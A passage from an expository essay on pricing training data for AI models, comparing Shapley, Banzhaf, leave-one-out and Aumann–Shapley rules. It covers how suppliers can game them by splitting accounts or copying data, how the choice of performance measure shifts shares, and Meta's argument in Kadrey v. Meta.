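*Energy-Based Learning for Cooperative Games* (Bian, Rong and colleagues, 2021) gives a version of this for a finite number of players. It extends the value function to give the average value when each player joins with a given probability. A player's Banzhaf value is the slope of the extended function with respect to that player's probability when every probability is one half. The Shapley value is the average of that slope as all the probabilities rise together from 0 to 1.

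Data Banzhaf gives every subset of the data the same weight, whatever its size, so its scores mostly reflect models trained on about half the data. With 10,000 items, about 95 per cent of all possible subsets contain between 49 and 51 per cent of the data.

In the running example, another unit of text adds value at a rate of 0.158 at full size and 0.224 at half size. The last column of the table gives these rates multiplied by the ten units. The column before it treats the text as ten indivisible units.

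| Score | Weight along the path | Total for ten whole units | Total for finely divided text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | all at $t = 1$ | 1.623 | 1.581 |
| Data Banzhaf | all near $t = 1/2$ | 2.345 | 2.236 |
| Item-level Shapley and Aumann–Shapley | even | 3.162 | 3.162 |
| Beta(16,1) | density $16(1-t)^{15}$ | 7.753 | 11.298 |

Leave-one-out and Data Banzhaf pay too little because text adds less value at the training-set sizes where they measure it than it does on average as the training set grows from nothing to its full size. With increasing returns, leave-one-out pays too much. If a model trained on $T$ units were worth $T^2$, a full model trained on 10 units would be worth 100, and leave-one-out would pay a total of 200 for finely divided text. Data Banzhaf would pay exactly 100, because the value added per unit would rise in a straight line, making its value at the midpoint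 equal to its average.

Beta(16,1) scores add up to more than three times the model's value because 81 per cent of the weight falls on models trained on less than a tenth of the text. Models trained on so little data may not be well defined. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) gives the example of a regression with 100 explanatory variables and 1,000 records, which has no unique solution when fitted to fewer than 100 records. Beta(16,1) would put about four-fifths of its weight on datasets that small, compared with a tenth for the Shapley value and practically none for Data Banzhaf. According to appliedAI's review, *Beta Shapley*, the method's implementation avoids part of this problem by skipping the smallest subsets.

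There is also an axiomatic argument for leave-one-out pricing. Samet and Tauman's Theorem B assumes that no price can be negative if adding data near the present quantities would never lower the value, even if it would have lowered the value of a smaller model. This stronger version of positivity leaves only marginal prices and their multiples.

Suppose $x$ units of general text and $y$ units of difficult specialist examples give a model a value of $x + y(x - 0.6)$. With one unit of each, the total is 1.4. The specialist examples lower the value of a model trained on little general text, but they add value to the full model at a rate of 0.4. Their average rate as both amounts grow together from 0 to 1 is −0.1, so under Aumann–Shapley prices their supplier would owe money for data that improves the model being sold. Leave-one-out pricing pays that supplier 0.4, but it also pays 2 for the general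 text, so the developer would owe 2.4 for a model worth 1.4.

### Rescaling to the full sum

A developer could keep a semivalue and multiply all the payments by the factor that makes them add up to the total. If all the data is interchangeable, the choice of semivalue then doesn't affect the payments. In the running example, any semivalue scores all units of text equally, so rescaling gives each unit 0.316, as Aumann–Shapley prices do.

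With several kinds of data, rescaling breaks additivity. In the earlier example, one product earns $\sqrt{x}$ from the first kind of data and another earns $y$ from the second. If the developer merges the two products' accounts, a single factor scales up both marginal contributions, and a third of the first product's income goes to the second supplier. With separate accounts, rescaling gives each supplier the whole income of 1 from its own product.

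| Score, rescaled to the total | Separate accounts: first kind, second kind | Merged accounts: first kind, second kind |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1, 1 | 0.667, 1.333 |
| Data Banzhaf | 1, 1 | 0.828, 1.172 |
| Aumann–Shapley | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Beta(16,1) | 1, 1 | 1.563, 0.437 |

To make leave-one-out scores add up to the total, the separate accounts must be rescaled by factors of 2 and 1, and the merged account by 4/3. The scores are additive across accounts, but the rescaled payments are not, because the factor changes with the value function. The developer can therefore move money between suppliers by merging or splitting its accounts, and which supplier gains depends on the score. Leave-one-out favours the second supplier and Beta(16,1) favours the first, so the choice of semivalue can also reverse a ranking. Kwon and Zou's point about constant multiples applies to rescaling one score,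 not to switching between scores.

Rescaling can also fail. If two news archives contain the same reports and a model needs only one of them, removing either leaves the model's value unchanged. Both leave-one-out values are therefore zero, and no scaling factor can make them add up to the model's value, even though the model would be worthless if both archives were removed.

### One book in *Kadrey v. Meta*

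In July 2023 a group of authors sued Meta in a federal court in California for copying their books to train its Llama language models. Meta's defence was fair use, a doctrine in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider several factors, including whether the copying harms the market for the work, and the authors pointed to a market for licensing books as training data. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta seeks summary judgment that Meta engaged in fair use* (2025), Meta asked the court in March 2025 to rule on fair use without a trial.

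Meta argued that a single book has almost no value as training data. *This Is How Meta AI Staffers Deemed More Than 7 Million Books* (2025) quotes an expert witness for the company, who said that one book changed a model's performance on standard benchmarks by less than 0.06 per cent, a change "no different from noise". Meta's lawyers wrote in the *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) that language models need enormous volumes of text, to which any individual book makes an "infinitesimally small and negligible contribution". They concluded that the authors' books have "insignificant and indeterminable economic value as training data", and that no market for licensing them could therefore form.

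The contribution Meta describes is a leave-one-out value, which can be tiny even when the joint contribution is very large. Meta's brief quotes an internal document saying that an advanced model needs "tens of trillions" of tokens. Suppose a model trains on 20 trillion tokens, a book has 100,000, and all the text is of equal quality. The training data is then equivalent to 200 million books. If the model's value grows with the square root of the amount of text, removing one book lowers that value by one part in 400 million. Removing half of the text lowers it by 29 per cent, and removing all of the text lowers it to zero. The leave-one-out values of all 200 million books add up to only half of the model's value, as in the running example.

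No benchmark could detect the loss of one such book. An effect of 0.06 per cent would be 240,000 times as large. If every book had an effect of that size, fewer than 1,700 books would account for the model's entire value. The expert's figure is therefore an upper limit set by the precision of the test, which cannot distinguish a book with an average share from a book worth nothing. Wang and Jia's rank correlation of 0.001 shows the same difficulty with single photographs in much smaller models.

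Meta has a stronger argument about the cost of negotiating. Publishers Weekly's *Meta wins AI copyright case but judge writes roadmap for authors revenge* reports that the company expected its generative AI products to earn $2 billion to $3 billion in 2025. Even if $2 billion of that went to data, the average share for each of the 200 million book-lengths of text would be $10, and the leave-one-out price would be $5. Meta pointed out that authors often keep the right to license their books, so a developer would need hundreds of thousands or even millions of negotiations. A $10 payment would not cover the cost of negotiating it. A book that improves a model more than average text does would earn more, but probably not enough to cover that cost.

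The US District Court for the Northern District of California granted Meta's motion in its *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*. The court begins the order by noting that a model's performance depends on the amount and quality of its training data.

Meta distinguished trade books from the archives of large news publishers and platforms such as Reddit, which can supply a great deal of text under one agreement. Combining text this way saves on negotiation and also raises the text's leave-one-out value. In the running example, C earns 1.107 for its seven units when each is priced separately at its leave-one-out value, but withdrawing the whole archive would cost the developer 1.430. Authors would gain in the same way by licensing their books together, although Meta argued that an intermediary could represent only a small set of rights holders and could not come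 close to meeting a developer's need for text.

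## Splitting accounts and copying data

Authors who receive leave-one-out prices gain by licensing their books as a group, but under some of the rules that divide the full value, a contributor can gain by splitting one archive across several accounts. It can also submit the same archive more than once. Splitting changes only the record of who supplied what, whereas copying adds items to the training set. A rule that prevents gains from splitting can still reward copying.

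### Seven accounts for one archive

Suppose C opens seven accounts and puts one unit of text in each. The model is still worth 3.162.

| Rule | C's pay with one account | C's pay with seven accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Owner-level Shapley value | 1.928 | 2.265 |
| Serial rule | 1.756 | 2.333 |
| Aumann–Shapley prices | 2.214 | 2.214 |
| Data Banzhaf | 1.873 | 1.666 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.430 | 1.136 |

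There are now nine players at owner level. When B joins, anywhere from zero to eight single units are already there, each number equally likely, so B's share is $(\sqrt{10} + \sqrt{9} - \sqrt{1})/9 = 0.574$. The other eight accounts are identical, so each gets 0.324. A's share drops from 0.471 to 0.324 because its unit now comes first in a ninth of the orders instead of a third.

Under the serial rule, all nine accounts add text at the same speed until the model has nine units and is worth 3, which gives each account 0.333. The rule favours small accounts, and all of C's accounts are now small. If C divides its archive more and more finely, its pay approaches its stand-alone value of 2.646, and A's pay falls from 0.577 to 0.177. If C stops at seven one-unit accounts, B can respond by splitting its own two units. There are then ten equal accounts, and both rules pay 0.316 per unit, the Aumann–Shapley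 price.

Lee and colleagues call this manipulation of owner-level values a *shell company attack*. They prove that it pays on average when all the data comes from one population and the gains from successive items follow a certain pattern. If $d_s$ is the expected gain from adding one more item to $s$ items, the condition is

$$d_s + d_{s+2} > 2\,d_{s+1}.$$

For a smooth curve, this means a positive third derivative. With diminishing returns, the condition holds if the gains shrink by less at each step, as they do for the square root. If the model were worth $T^2$ for $T$ units, the two sides would be equal and splitting would change nothing at owner level. In that case the serial rule would reward merging, since A and B would get 18 as one account and 14 as two.

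The attack also worked on a version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, trained further on 30 images of each of four brands' logos. Splitting Google's and Sprite's images into accounts of 20 and 10 raised both brands' total shares. Google and Sprite even received more credit than Vodafone for images generated in response to a request for Vodafone's logo. The sums of item-level values stayed stable.

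Splitting is also profitable when contributors need each other. In the all-or-nothing translation model, the English and French suppliers each get half. If the English supplier puts each half of its text in a separate account, the model needs all three accounts and each gets a third, so the English supplier gets 2/3. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) shows that if a model needs all $n$ contributors and one of them splits into $k$ accounts, its Shapley pay rises by a factor of $nk/(n+k-1)$. Each further account adds less, so a fee per account would limit splitting. The English supplier's second account adds 1/6 of the model's value and its third adds 1/12, so a fee of a tenth of the model's value would make the third unprofitable. Honest suppliers with small archives would have to pay the fee too.

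### Sprumont's theorem

Sprumont proved in 2005 that Aumann–Shapley pricing is the only additive, budget-balanced rule that satisfies the dummy axiom and *No Merging or Splitting*, the condition that agents never profit from splitting or merging their demands. The theorem concerns goods in whole units, for which Aumann–Shapley pricing is the item-level Shapley value. Accounts created by a split hold interchangeable data, so the model's value depends on these accounts only through their total.

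Bahel and Trudeau (2013), in *Consistency requirements and pattern methods in cost sharing problems with technological cooperation*, prove a related result for a wider model. Their version of the axiom requires that when a contributor splits, neither that contributor's total nor anyone else's share changes.

1. Giving an account a new name counts as a split into one account. Names therefore cannot affect shares, and two contributors who supply equal amounts of data with the same effect on the value must get the same share. This is symmetry.
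2. Each contributor in turn splits into accounts of one unit. By the axiom, no contributor's total changes at any step.
3. Every account now holds a single unit and is either in or out, as in an ordinary cooperative game. Budget balance, additivity, the dummy axiom and symmetry leave only the Shapley value.
4. Merging the accounts again gives each contributor the sum of its units' Shapley values.

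In the running example, step 3 has ten players who get 0.316 each, and step 4 gives C seven of these shares.

Bahel and Trudeau also give a reason why an agent's split should leave everyone else's share unchanged. In one of their examples, an agent pays 4 towards a joint cost whether or not it splits, but its split lowers a second agent's bill from 2 to 1. The first agent could charge the second up to 1 for splitting. In a data market, a publisher could likewise charge another publisher that would gain from its split.

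All three of the other conditions in the theorem are necessary. Contributors also gain nothing by splitting under three other rules, each of which breaks one of those conditions. A flat rate per unit breaks the dummy axiom, marginal prices break budget balance, and marginal prices scaled up to match the total break additivity.

This theorem and Friedman and Moulin's together imply that no additive rule satisfying the dummy axiom can discourage both splitting and withholding, because Aumann–Shapley pricing is not demand monotonic. Suppose again that a model is worth 1 if it has at least one unit of text and one of labels, and that the label supplier delivers two units. The item-level Shapley value then pays the text supplier 2/3 for delivering one unit but only 2/5 for delivering three.

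To protect against splitting, the developer must also count data in units that contributors cannot change. Otherwise, a supplier in the all-or-nothing translation model could raise its item-level share by cutting its file into pieces, without opening more accounts.

### Submitting the same text twice

Now suppose C keeps one account but submits its seven units twice, and the copies add nothing to the model. The developer values the text item by item, and the items are very small.

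As in the heap of corn, let every item arrive at a random moment between 0 and 1. By time $t$, a fraction $t$ of A's and B's text has arrived. A page of C's is there if at least one of its two copies is, which has probability $1-(1-t)^2 = 2t - t^2$. The amount of distinct text at time $t$ is therefore

$$3t + 7(2t - t^2) = 17t - 7t^2.$$

One of C's items adds value only if its twin has not yet arrived, which has probability $1-t$. C has submitted 14 units, and each new unit of distinct text adds value at the rate $1/(2\sqrt{17t-7t^2})$, so C's pay is

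$$\int_0^1 \frac{14\,(1-t)}{2\sqrt{17t - 7t^2}}\,dt \approx 2.372.$$

Without the copies, C's pay was 2.214. The copies reduce A's pay from 0.316 to 0.263 and B's from 0.632 to 0.527. Submitting the archive three times would bring C about 2.44. With more copies, C's pay would approach its stand-alone value of 2.646, because some copy of every page of the archive would be present almost from the start. Sprumont's theorem doesn't rule this out because it concerns how a given set of units is divided among accounts, and C has added units.

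Copying is profitable at owner level for the same reason. If C submits its whole archive under a second account, the two accounts together earn what the archive adds when the first of them joins. The second account raises the chance that the archive joins before both A and B from 1/3 to 1/2, and lowers the chance that it joins after both from 1/3 to 1/6. The archive adds 2.646 if it joins before both, but only 1.430 if it joins after both.

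| Accounts holding C's archive | Owner-level Shapley value | Data Banzhaf | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.928 | 1.873 | 1.430 |
| 2 | 2.130 | 1.873 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.243 | 1.404 | 0 |

Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) prove in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* that submitting a copy under a second account never lowers a contributor's total Shapley pay if returns diminish, meaning that data adds no more to a larger group than to a smaller group within it. They also prove that one copy leaves the contributor's total Banzhaf pay unchanged, as in the table.

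Their condition excludes data that is useful only in combination, and copying such data can reduce a supplier's share. If the English supplier in the all-or-nothing translation model submits its whole text under two accounts, the model needs only one of those accounts but still needs the French supplier. The English supplier's total share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, whereas dividing the text between the two accounts raised it to 2/3.

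### What copy-proof payments give up

*Towards Optimal Prior-Free Permissionless Rebate Mechanisms* (2023), a work on rebates in cryptocurrency markets, states that no rule can satisfy budget balance, symmetry, the dummy axiom and additivity while also being *Sybil-proof*, meaning that nobody profits by posing as several participants. Only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms, and it rewards copying, so any remedy must give up at least one axiom.

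Banzhaf scores don't satisfy budget balance, and this is hard to fix. If the developer scales the scores up to the full 3.162, C gets 1.976 with one account and 2.199 with two copies of its archive, so copying becomes profitable again. Banzhaf scores also don't protect C from thieves. If someone else submits C's archive, the thief and C get 0.936 each. Lee and colleagues object to Banzhaf and leave-one-out values for this reason, since both discourage contributors from copying their own data but don't deter "pure infringers" who contribute nothing original.

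In *A Marketplace for Data*, Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018) show that a seller can raise its Shapley share from 1/2 to 2/3 by copying its data. They then reduce each seller's Shapley value according to how similar its data is to the other datasets in the market. Suppose, for illustration, that each other identical dataset halves a seller's pay. Two honest sellers with the same data then get 1/4 each instead of 1/2. If one of them adds a copy, the three datasets get 1/12 each, and the copier's total falls to 1/6. The rule breaks budget balance, and scaling the payments back up would return the copier to 2/3. It also breaks symmetry, because two datasets that improve every model equally can earn different amounts if one is more similar to other sellers' data.

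Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek (2019), in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments*, call that remedy heuristic and propose their own division of payments. No participant in their market receives anyone else's data, so nobody can resell it. But a participant can still submit its own data twice, and to prevent this, the payment rule must give up one of the four axioms.

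According to *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024), another proposal, by Xu and colleagues in 2021, values a dataset by its "volume", a determinant that measures how varied the data is, and ignores the model's performance. The reasoning is that repeating a data point adds no variety. Paying by volume breaks the dummy axiom, since varied but useless data would earn money. Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson (2023), in *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets*, keep the Shapley value but change the value function. Their function uses the "do" operation from Judea Pearl's theory of causation, which distinguishes setting a variable from observing it. Lee and colleagues point out that such a function is not always available.

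The asymmetric values of Zheng and colleagues assign no value to later copies, but they give up symmetry and require a trustworthy record of which data came first.

### Removing duplicates before valuation

A developer can also delete repeated items and compute a Shapley value for each remaining item. C then gets 2.214 regardless of how many copies it submits or accounts it uses. The axioms all still hold, but they apply to distinct items instead of accounts. Burnat and Davidson describe this combination, in which grouping similar items deals with copies and adding up the groups' values deals with splitting.

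After deleting a duplicate, the developer must still decide whom to pay for the remaining copy. If two accounts submit the same archive, the developer cannot tell from its contents whether the accounts belong to one owner, to two owners who both have rights to it, or to an owner and a thief. If the payment were divided equally between accounts, an owner with one of the two accounts could raise its share from 1/2 to 2/3 by opening another. The developer therefore needs evidence of ownership, such as licences.

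Near-copies are harder to find. Burnat and Davidson tested a rule that treats accounts with closely matching data as one player and computes the value using one representative from each group. Their market had eight contributors with 60 examples each, and one of them cheated. The table gives the cheater's total pay as a multiple of its honest pay, averaged over 50 runs.

| Manipulation | Shapley value by account | Shapley value after grouping similar data | Shapley value with true owners known |
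|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting into three accounts | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Copies under several accounts | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Near-copies under several accounts | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Grouping removed the gain from copies and near-copies but did not reduce the gain from splitting, since the cheater's accounts had no examples in common. The result for near-copies depended on the similarity threshold. On a scale where 1 means identical, the cheater earned 0.96 times its honest pay at thresholds of 0.95 and above, but 1.25 times at 0.85. A loose threshold puts honest contributors in the same group as the cheater. If a group divides its pay equally by account, a cheater with three accounts grouped with one honest contributor gets three-quarters of it. For pure splitting, the 0.85 threshold raised the gain from 1.60 without grouping to 1.84.

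The right threshold also varies with the kind of data. For photographs, a threshold of 0.90 or above stopped near-copies. For news articles, 0.90 or below worked, while at 0.95 and above near-copies could get past the filter and earn the cheater up to 1.78 times its honest pay. The articles' numerical representations had a smaller scale, so the same amount of noise moved them further from the originals. Burnat and Davidson propose finding the range of workable thresholds in advance by simulating near-copies and checking how often the filter would join unrelated contributors. On STL-10, a photograph dataset they had not used to develop the method, they predicted that thresholds of 0.78 or above would work. In the test, the cheater's gain was 1.70 at 0.75 and disappeared at 0.80 and above.

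A filter that catches only some of the copies removes a less than proportional share of the gain from copying. In the running example, catching half of C's copies would leave C with 2.306, which removes only about 42 per cent of C's gain.

The near-copies in these experiments were original examples with a little random noise added to their numerical representations. A paraphrase can differ from its source much more, perhaps by as much as two reporters' independent accounts of the same event differ. In that case, a threshold loose enough to catch the paraphrase would also group the two reporters' accounts together. Unlike the copies in C's archive, a paraphrase may also teach a model something the original did not. If a filter deletes the paraphrase, the paraphraser earns nothing for that improvement, but if the filter keeps it, the paraphraser takes part of what the original would have earned.

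## Which number is being divided

Contributors can change their shares by splitting or copying their data, but whoever computes the shares can change them more easily by changing the value function. Every rule so far takes a function $v$ or $f$ as given. For a model, someone has to decide how to train the hypothetical models that use only some of the data, how to score them, and what a model with no data is worth. *The surprising amount of arbitrariness in Shapley-value data valuation*, Diehl and Wilson's first paper on the subject, points out that many of these decisions lie outside the machine-learning task itself.

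### One fraud filter, three measures

Suppose a bank and a retailer supply records of past payments, and a developer uses them to train a filter that blocks fraud. The developer tests the filter on 100 payments, of which 20 are fraudulent. The filter gives a confidence level with each verdict.

| Data from | Frauds blocked | Honest payments blocked | Correct verdicts | Confidence in each verdict |
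|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80% |
| the bank | 20 | 10 | 90 | 90% |
| the retailer | 12 | 0 | 92 | 99.9% |
| both | 20 | 4 | 96 | 96% |

*Accuracy* counts correct verdicts. *Log loss* adds up $\log_2(1/p)$ over all the payments, where $p$ is the probability that the filter gave to the truth, so a confident mistake adds far more than a hesitant one. The four filters have log losses of 72.2, 46.9, 79.9 and 24.2 bits. For *revenue*, suppose the developer earns $10 for each fraud blocked and pays $2 for each honest payment blocked. The filters then earn the developer $0, $180, $120 and $192.

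The next table divides the improvement over the filter with no data, using the owner-level Shapley value.

| Measure | Bank | Retailer | Bank's percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (verdicts) | 7 | 9 | 44 |
| Log loss (bits) | 40.5 | 7.5 | 84 |
| Revenue (dollars) | 126 | 66 | 66 |

The retailer does better on accuracy because its data never leads the filter to block an honest payment. It does much worse on log loss because the filter trained on its data alone gives each of the eight frauds it misses a 99.9 per cent probability of being honest.

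The developer can measure the accuracy or log loss of any model it trains, but it sees revenue only for the filter it sells. This makes revenue harder to use, even though it is the obvious measure if the contributors are sharing revenue. To work out what a filter trained on the bank's records alone would have earned, the developer would have to estimate how customers and rivals would have responded to it.

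Reversals like this also happen with real data. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, valued 100 training records from each of eight public datasets. They kept the models and random samples fixed, changed only the performance measure, and compared the rankings by rank correlation, which is −1 when one order reverses the other. Between accuracy and the F1 score, the correlation for Shapley values was 0.95 on a breast cancer dataset, −0.19 on *Titanic* passenger records and −0.47 on credit data. Between accuracy and log loss, it was −0.59 on both the breast cancer and credit data.

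Data Banzhaf was steadier between accuracy and F1, with correlations of at least 0.75 on seven of the eight datasets. Between accuracy and log loss, its correlations ranged from −0.53 to 0.38. The players in these tests were single records, and the ranking of a few large data owners may change less often.

### What additivity does and doesn't protect

The bank's share depends on whether accuracy or revenue is divided, but by additivity both can be computed from its shares of frauds blocked and honest payments blocked. Of the 20 frauds blocked, the bank's Shapley share is 14 and the retailer's is 6. Of the 4 honest payments blocked, the bank's share is 7 and the retailer's is −3, because adding the retailer's data reduces these false alarms. Each fraud blocked raises accuracy by one and each false alarm lowers it by one, so the bank's share of accuracy is $14 - 7 = 7$. Each fraud blocked adds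 10 to revenue and each false alarm subtracts 2, so the bank's share of revenue is $140 - 14 = 126$.

Two numbers per contributor are therefore enough for any measure that weights frauds and false alarms. If a false alarm counts $w$ times as much as a missed fraud, the bank gets $14 - 7w$ and the retailer $6 + 3w$, so the retailer gets more once $w$ exceeds $0.8$. Tamine and colleagues build on this idea by representing each record as a pair of scores and asking how far the weights can move before a given number of pairs of records swap ranks. Additivity also helps a developer who trains a chatbot to be both helpful and harmless. If the developer changes the balance between the two goals, it can combine the existing shares in the new proportions without any retraining.

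This works only for sums. The F1 score is a ratio, so its shares cannot be calculated from the shares of frauds and false alarms. Revenue may not be a weighted sum of test results either, because customers may ignore small improvements but switch in large numbers once a model overtakes its rivals.

Transforming the score changes the shares even if every model keeps its rank. In the running example, a model trained on $T$ units of text is worth $\sqrt{T}$. Scoring it by $T$ or $T^2$ instead would not change which of two models a developer prefers. The table gives A's percentage of the total.

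| Score | Serial rule | Owner-level Shapley value | Aumann–Shapley prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{T}$ | 18.3 | 14.9 | 10 |
| $T$ | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| $T^2$ | 3 | 10 | 10 |

When all the text is interchangeable, Aumann–Shapley prices give the same shares whichever number is divided, but the shares can change when the data are of different kinds. Suppose the developer's two products earn $\sqrt{x}$ and $y$, where $x$ and $y$ are the amounts of two kinds of data, and it has one unit of each. Each kind gets half of the total. If the developer divides the square of the total instead, the first kind's share falls to 42 per cent, because squaring gives more weight to the larger models on the diagonal path, and the first kind adds most of its value to the small ones.

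Marginal prices, scaled up to the full sum, keep the same percentages under any smooth increasing transformation, because the transformation multiplies every marginal contribution at the full dataset by the same factor. But the scaling breaks additivity, so a developer who uses these prices to avoid this problem can again move money by merging accounts.

### Diehl and Wilson's three families

Diehl and Wilson group the choices open to an analyst into three families, each containing many measures that the analyst could defend.

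- *Small datasets.* A method that works on the full dataset may fail on a tiny part of it. The analyst could switch to a simpler method, or treat any subset below some threshold as if it held no data. OpenDataVal, a widely used software package, ignores subsets of fewer than five records by default, whatever the task.
- *Transformed scores.* Any increasing transformation of a score ranks models in the same order. For predictions of a quantity, the mean squared error and its square root are both standard.
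- *Cost ratios.* For yes-or-no predictions, *net benefit* is the rate of correct alarms minus the rate of false alarms times $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ reflects how costly a false alarm is. The right $p$ is rarely certain.

Diehl and Wilson tested all three families on benchmark datasets, most of them medical or social. They scaled the Shapley payouts so that the average record received 1, then computed the difference between each record's highest and lowest payout within a family. On the credit data, moving the small-dataset threshold between zero and a tenth of the dataset changed the median record's payout by about 5 times the average payout, and some records' by up to 15 times. The rankings also changed. If a developer discarded the lowest-valued tenth of the records, the choice of measure would determine whether 2 to 5 per cent of all records were kept, in every dataset and family. For a dataset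 of 1,000 records, that is 20 to 50 records, compared with 100 discarded.

Changing the small-dataset threshold hardly affected Data Banzhaf's rankings, because the method gives small subsets little weight. Under the other two families, its rankings were about as unstable as the Shapley rankings.

These ranges are for single records, and some gains and losses would cancel for a supplier with many. Diehl and Wilson tested this with 100 random groups, each holding a tenth of a dataset, and found that a biased analyst could still raise a chosen group's total. A real supplier's records resemble one another more than a random group's do, so their gains and losses probably cancel less.

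The manipulation takes little effort. An analyst who wants to favour one supplier lists several defensible measures, computes everyone's shares under each, and reports the most favourable. If the measures differ only in how they score a model, the analyst can train each smaller model once and rescore it. To search over thresholds, the analyst saves the average score at each subset size and recombines the averages. Cost ratios require almost no search, because a group's total changes linearly with the weight on false alarms, so its best case is always at one end of the permitted range. Diehl and Wilson let $p$ vary from 0.5 to 0.6, which moves the weight from 1 to 1.5. With the counts in the fraud example, that increase cuts the bank's percentage from 44 to 25.

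The three families differ in how arbitrary they are. A cost ratio describes a real quantity, which a developer can narrow down using sales records and refund claims. For a transformed score, there is nothing to estimate until someone ties the score to money. The small-dataset threshold concerns models that nobody will sell.

### The value of very small datasets

Leave-one-out values avoid this problem because they never use small datasets. Aumann–Shapley prices and the serial rule still have it because their paths start from an empty dataset.

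If the developer decides that a model trained on fewer than four units of text is no better than an untrained one, the full model is still worth 3.162.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner-level Shapley value, every model counts | 0.471 | 0.764 | 1.928 |
| Owner-level Shapley value, four-unit threshold | 0.085 | 0.170 | 2.907 |
| Serial rule, every model counts | 0.577 | 0.829 | 1.756 |
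| Serial rule, four-unit threshold | 0 | 1.118 | 2.044 |
| Aumann–Shapley prices, either way | 0.316 | 0.632 | 2.214 |

With the threshold, B loses most of its Shapley share, but its serial share rises by a third. By the time the model reaches four units on the serial path, A has no text left to add, so B and C split all the value the model has at that point.

Aumann–Shapley prices stay the same here, again because the text is interchangeable, but they change when kinds of data differ. In the earlier example of general and specialist text, worth $x + x^2y$ with one unit of each, the specialist text got 0.333 out of 2. If models with less than a tenth of the data are worth nothing, and the value jumps to its usual level as the total amount of text passes that mark, the specialist text gets about 0.38. Its share rises because the rule credits the jump equally to both kinds, whereas without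 the threshold general text would have earned nearly all of that value.

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* avoids retraining on subsets by computing a Shapley value at each update of a single training run and adding up the results, which additivity allows. This changes the value function, so the shares describe the effect each piece of data had during that run rather than what a model trained without it would have been worth.

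### Shares for the algorithm

All of these measures credit the whole value to the data. Yona, Ghorbani and Zou (2021), in *Who's responsible?*, include the learning algorithm as one more player. A group of contributors that lacks the new algorithm uses a baseline algorithm instead. Let $v_1(S)$ be the value of the model that the new algorithm produces from the data of group $S$, and $v_0(S)$ the value with the baseline. The algorithm's share is then

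$$\varphi_{\text{alg}} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} \operatorname{avg}_{|S|=k}\bigl[v_1(S) - v_0(S)\bigr],$$

the improvement over the baseline averaged first over the groups of each size and then over all sizes. Yona and colleagues prove that this is the only division satisfying versions of the four Shapley axioms and one more, under which the algorithm and a contributor earn the same if they always have the same effect. An algorithm identical to the baseline earns nothing.

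In the running example, suppose the baseline algorithm gets half as much value out of any text as the new one. The new algorithm raises the full model's value by 1.581, but its share is only 0.921, or 29 per cent of the total, because the improvement also depends on the text. If the baseline is worth nothing, the algorithm's share rises to 1.842, or 58 per cent. With finely divided text, that share would be two-thirds. If the developer lists computing power as another indispensable player, the three contributors together keep only 25 per cent of the value. The developer gains by listing its own inputs separately, as the English supplier did by opening extra accounts.

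Yona and colleagues compared a random forest, which combines many decision trees, with a logistic regression baseline. On records of 1,000 people, the random forest predicted ovarian cancer with 69.0 per cent accuracy and the baseline with 71.9 per cent. The random forest still received a positive share, because the share is averaged over training-set sizes and the forest did better on smaller sets. This result is useful for judging the algorithm, but it is a poor reason to pay the developer when the final model is worse than the baseline.

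They also trained a classifier to tell men from women in photographs. It was 22.9 percentage points more accurate for white men than for black women, and they attributed 22.1 points of that gap to the algorithm and the rest to the unbalanced training photographs. Their baseline was a perfectly even-handed classifier, which could be one that gives the same answer for every photograph. By the formula, 22.1 is the average gap over training sets of all sizes, so the gap was about as large with little data as with all of it. A baseline that learned from the photographs could have given a different split.

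Shi, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *AME*, go further and divide the income from a generated image among training images, base models, prompts and "builder effort", the human work of tuning and combining models. They score each group of inputs by how closely its images resemble the final one, then convert the resulting Shapley values into percentages of the revenue. The percentages therefore depend on the formula for resemblance, and nothing links that formula to what customers pay. They also set their own rules for valuing incomplete groups. In the training stage, for instance, a base model alone or effort alone counts as zero.

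In one stage, the method gave builder effort a share of 0.643 and divided the rest among three component models. The average judgement of 100 volunteers was 0.62. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Shi and colleagues tuned several of the method's settings to match human judgements and the volunteers had no money at stake.

Computing power and salaried staff have market prices, and a firm that rents out chips charges a fee rather than taking a share of the model's value. Deducting these costs first leaves fewer players to divide the rest among.

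### Fixed costs and the untrained model

Suppose the developer in the running example pays a fixed cost of 1 to train any model, which leaves 2.162 to divide. If the developer also subtracts the cost from the value of every hypothetical model, whoever joins first bears it, so each contributor bears a third under the owner-level Shapley value. A's share falls by 71 per cent, from 0.471 to 0.138, while C's falls by 17 per cent, from 1.928 to 1.594. Each contributor also bears a third under the serial rule, which leaves A with 0.244. If the developer instead deducted the cost only from the final total and reduced every share by the same proportion, A would receive 0.322 under the Shapley value.

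Aumann–Shapley prices need an extra principle to cover a fixed cost, because the formula averages rates of change and a cost incurred all at once has none. Mirman, Samet and Tauman illustrate the problem in *An Axiomatic Approach to the Allocation of a Fixed Cost Through Prices* with a cost of $x_1 + x_2 + C$ for one unit each of two goods. Consistency requires equal prices, since the goods affect the cost in the same way. But if the cost is split into $x_1$ and $x_2 + C$, additivity gives a price of 1 for the first good and $1 + C$ for the second.

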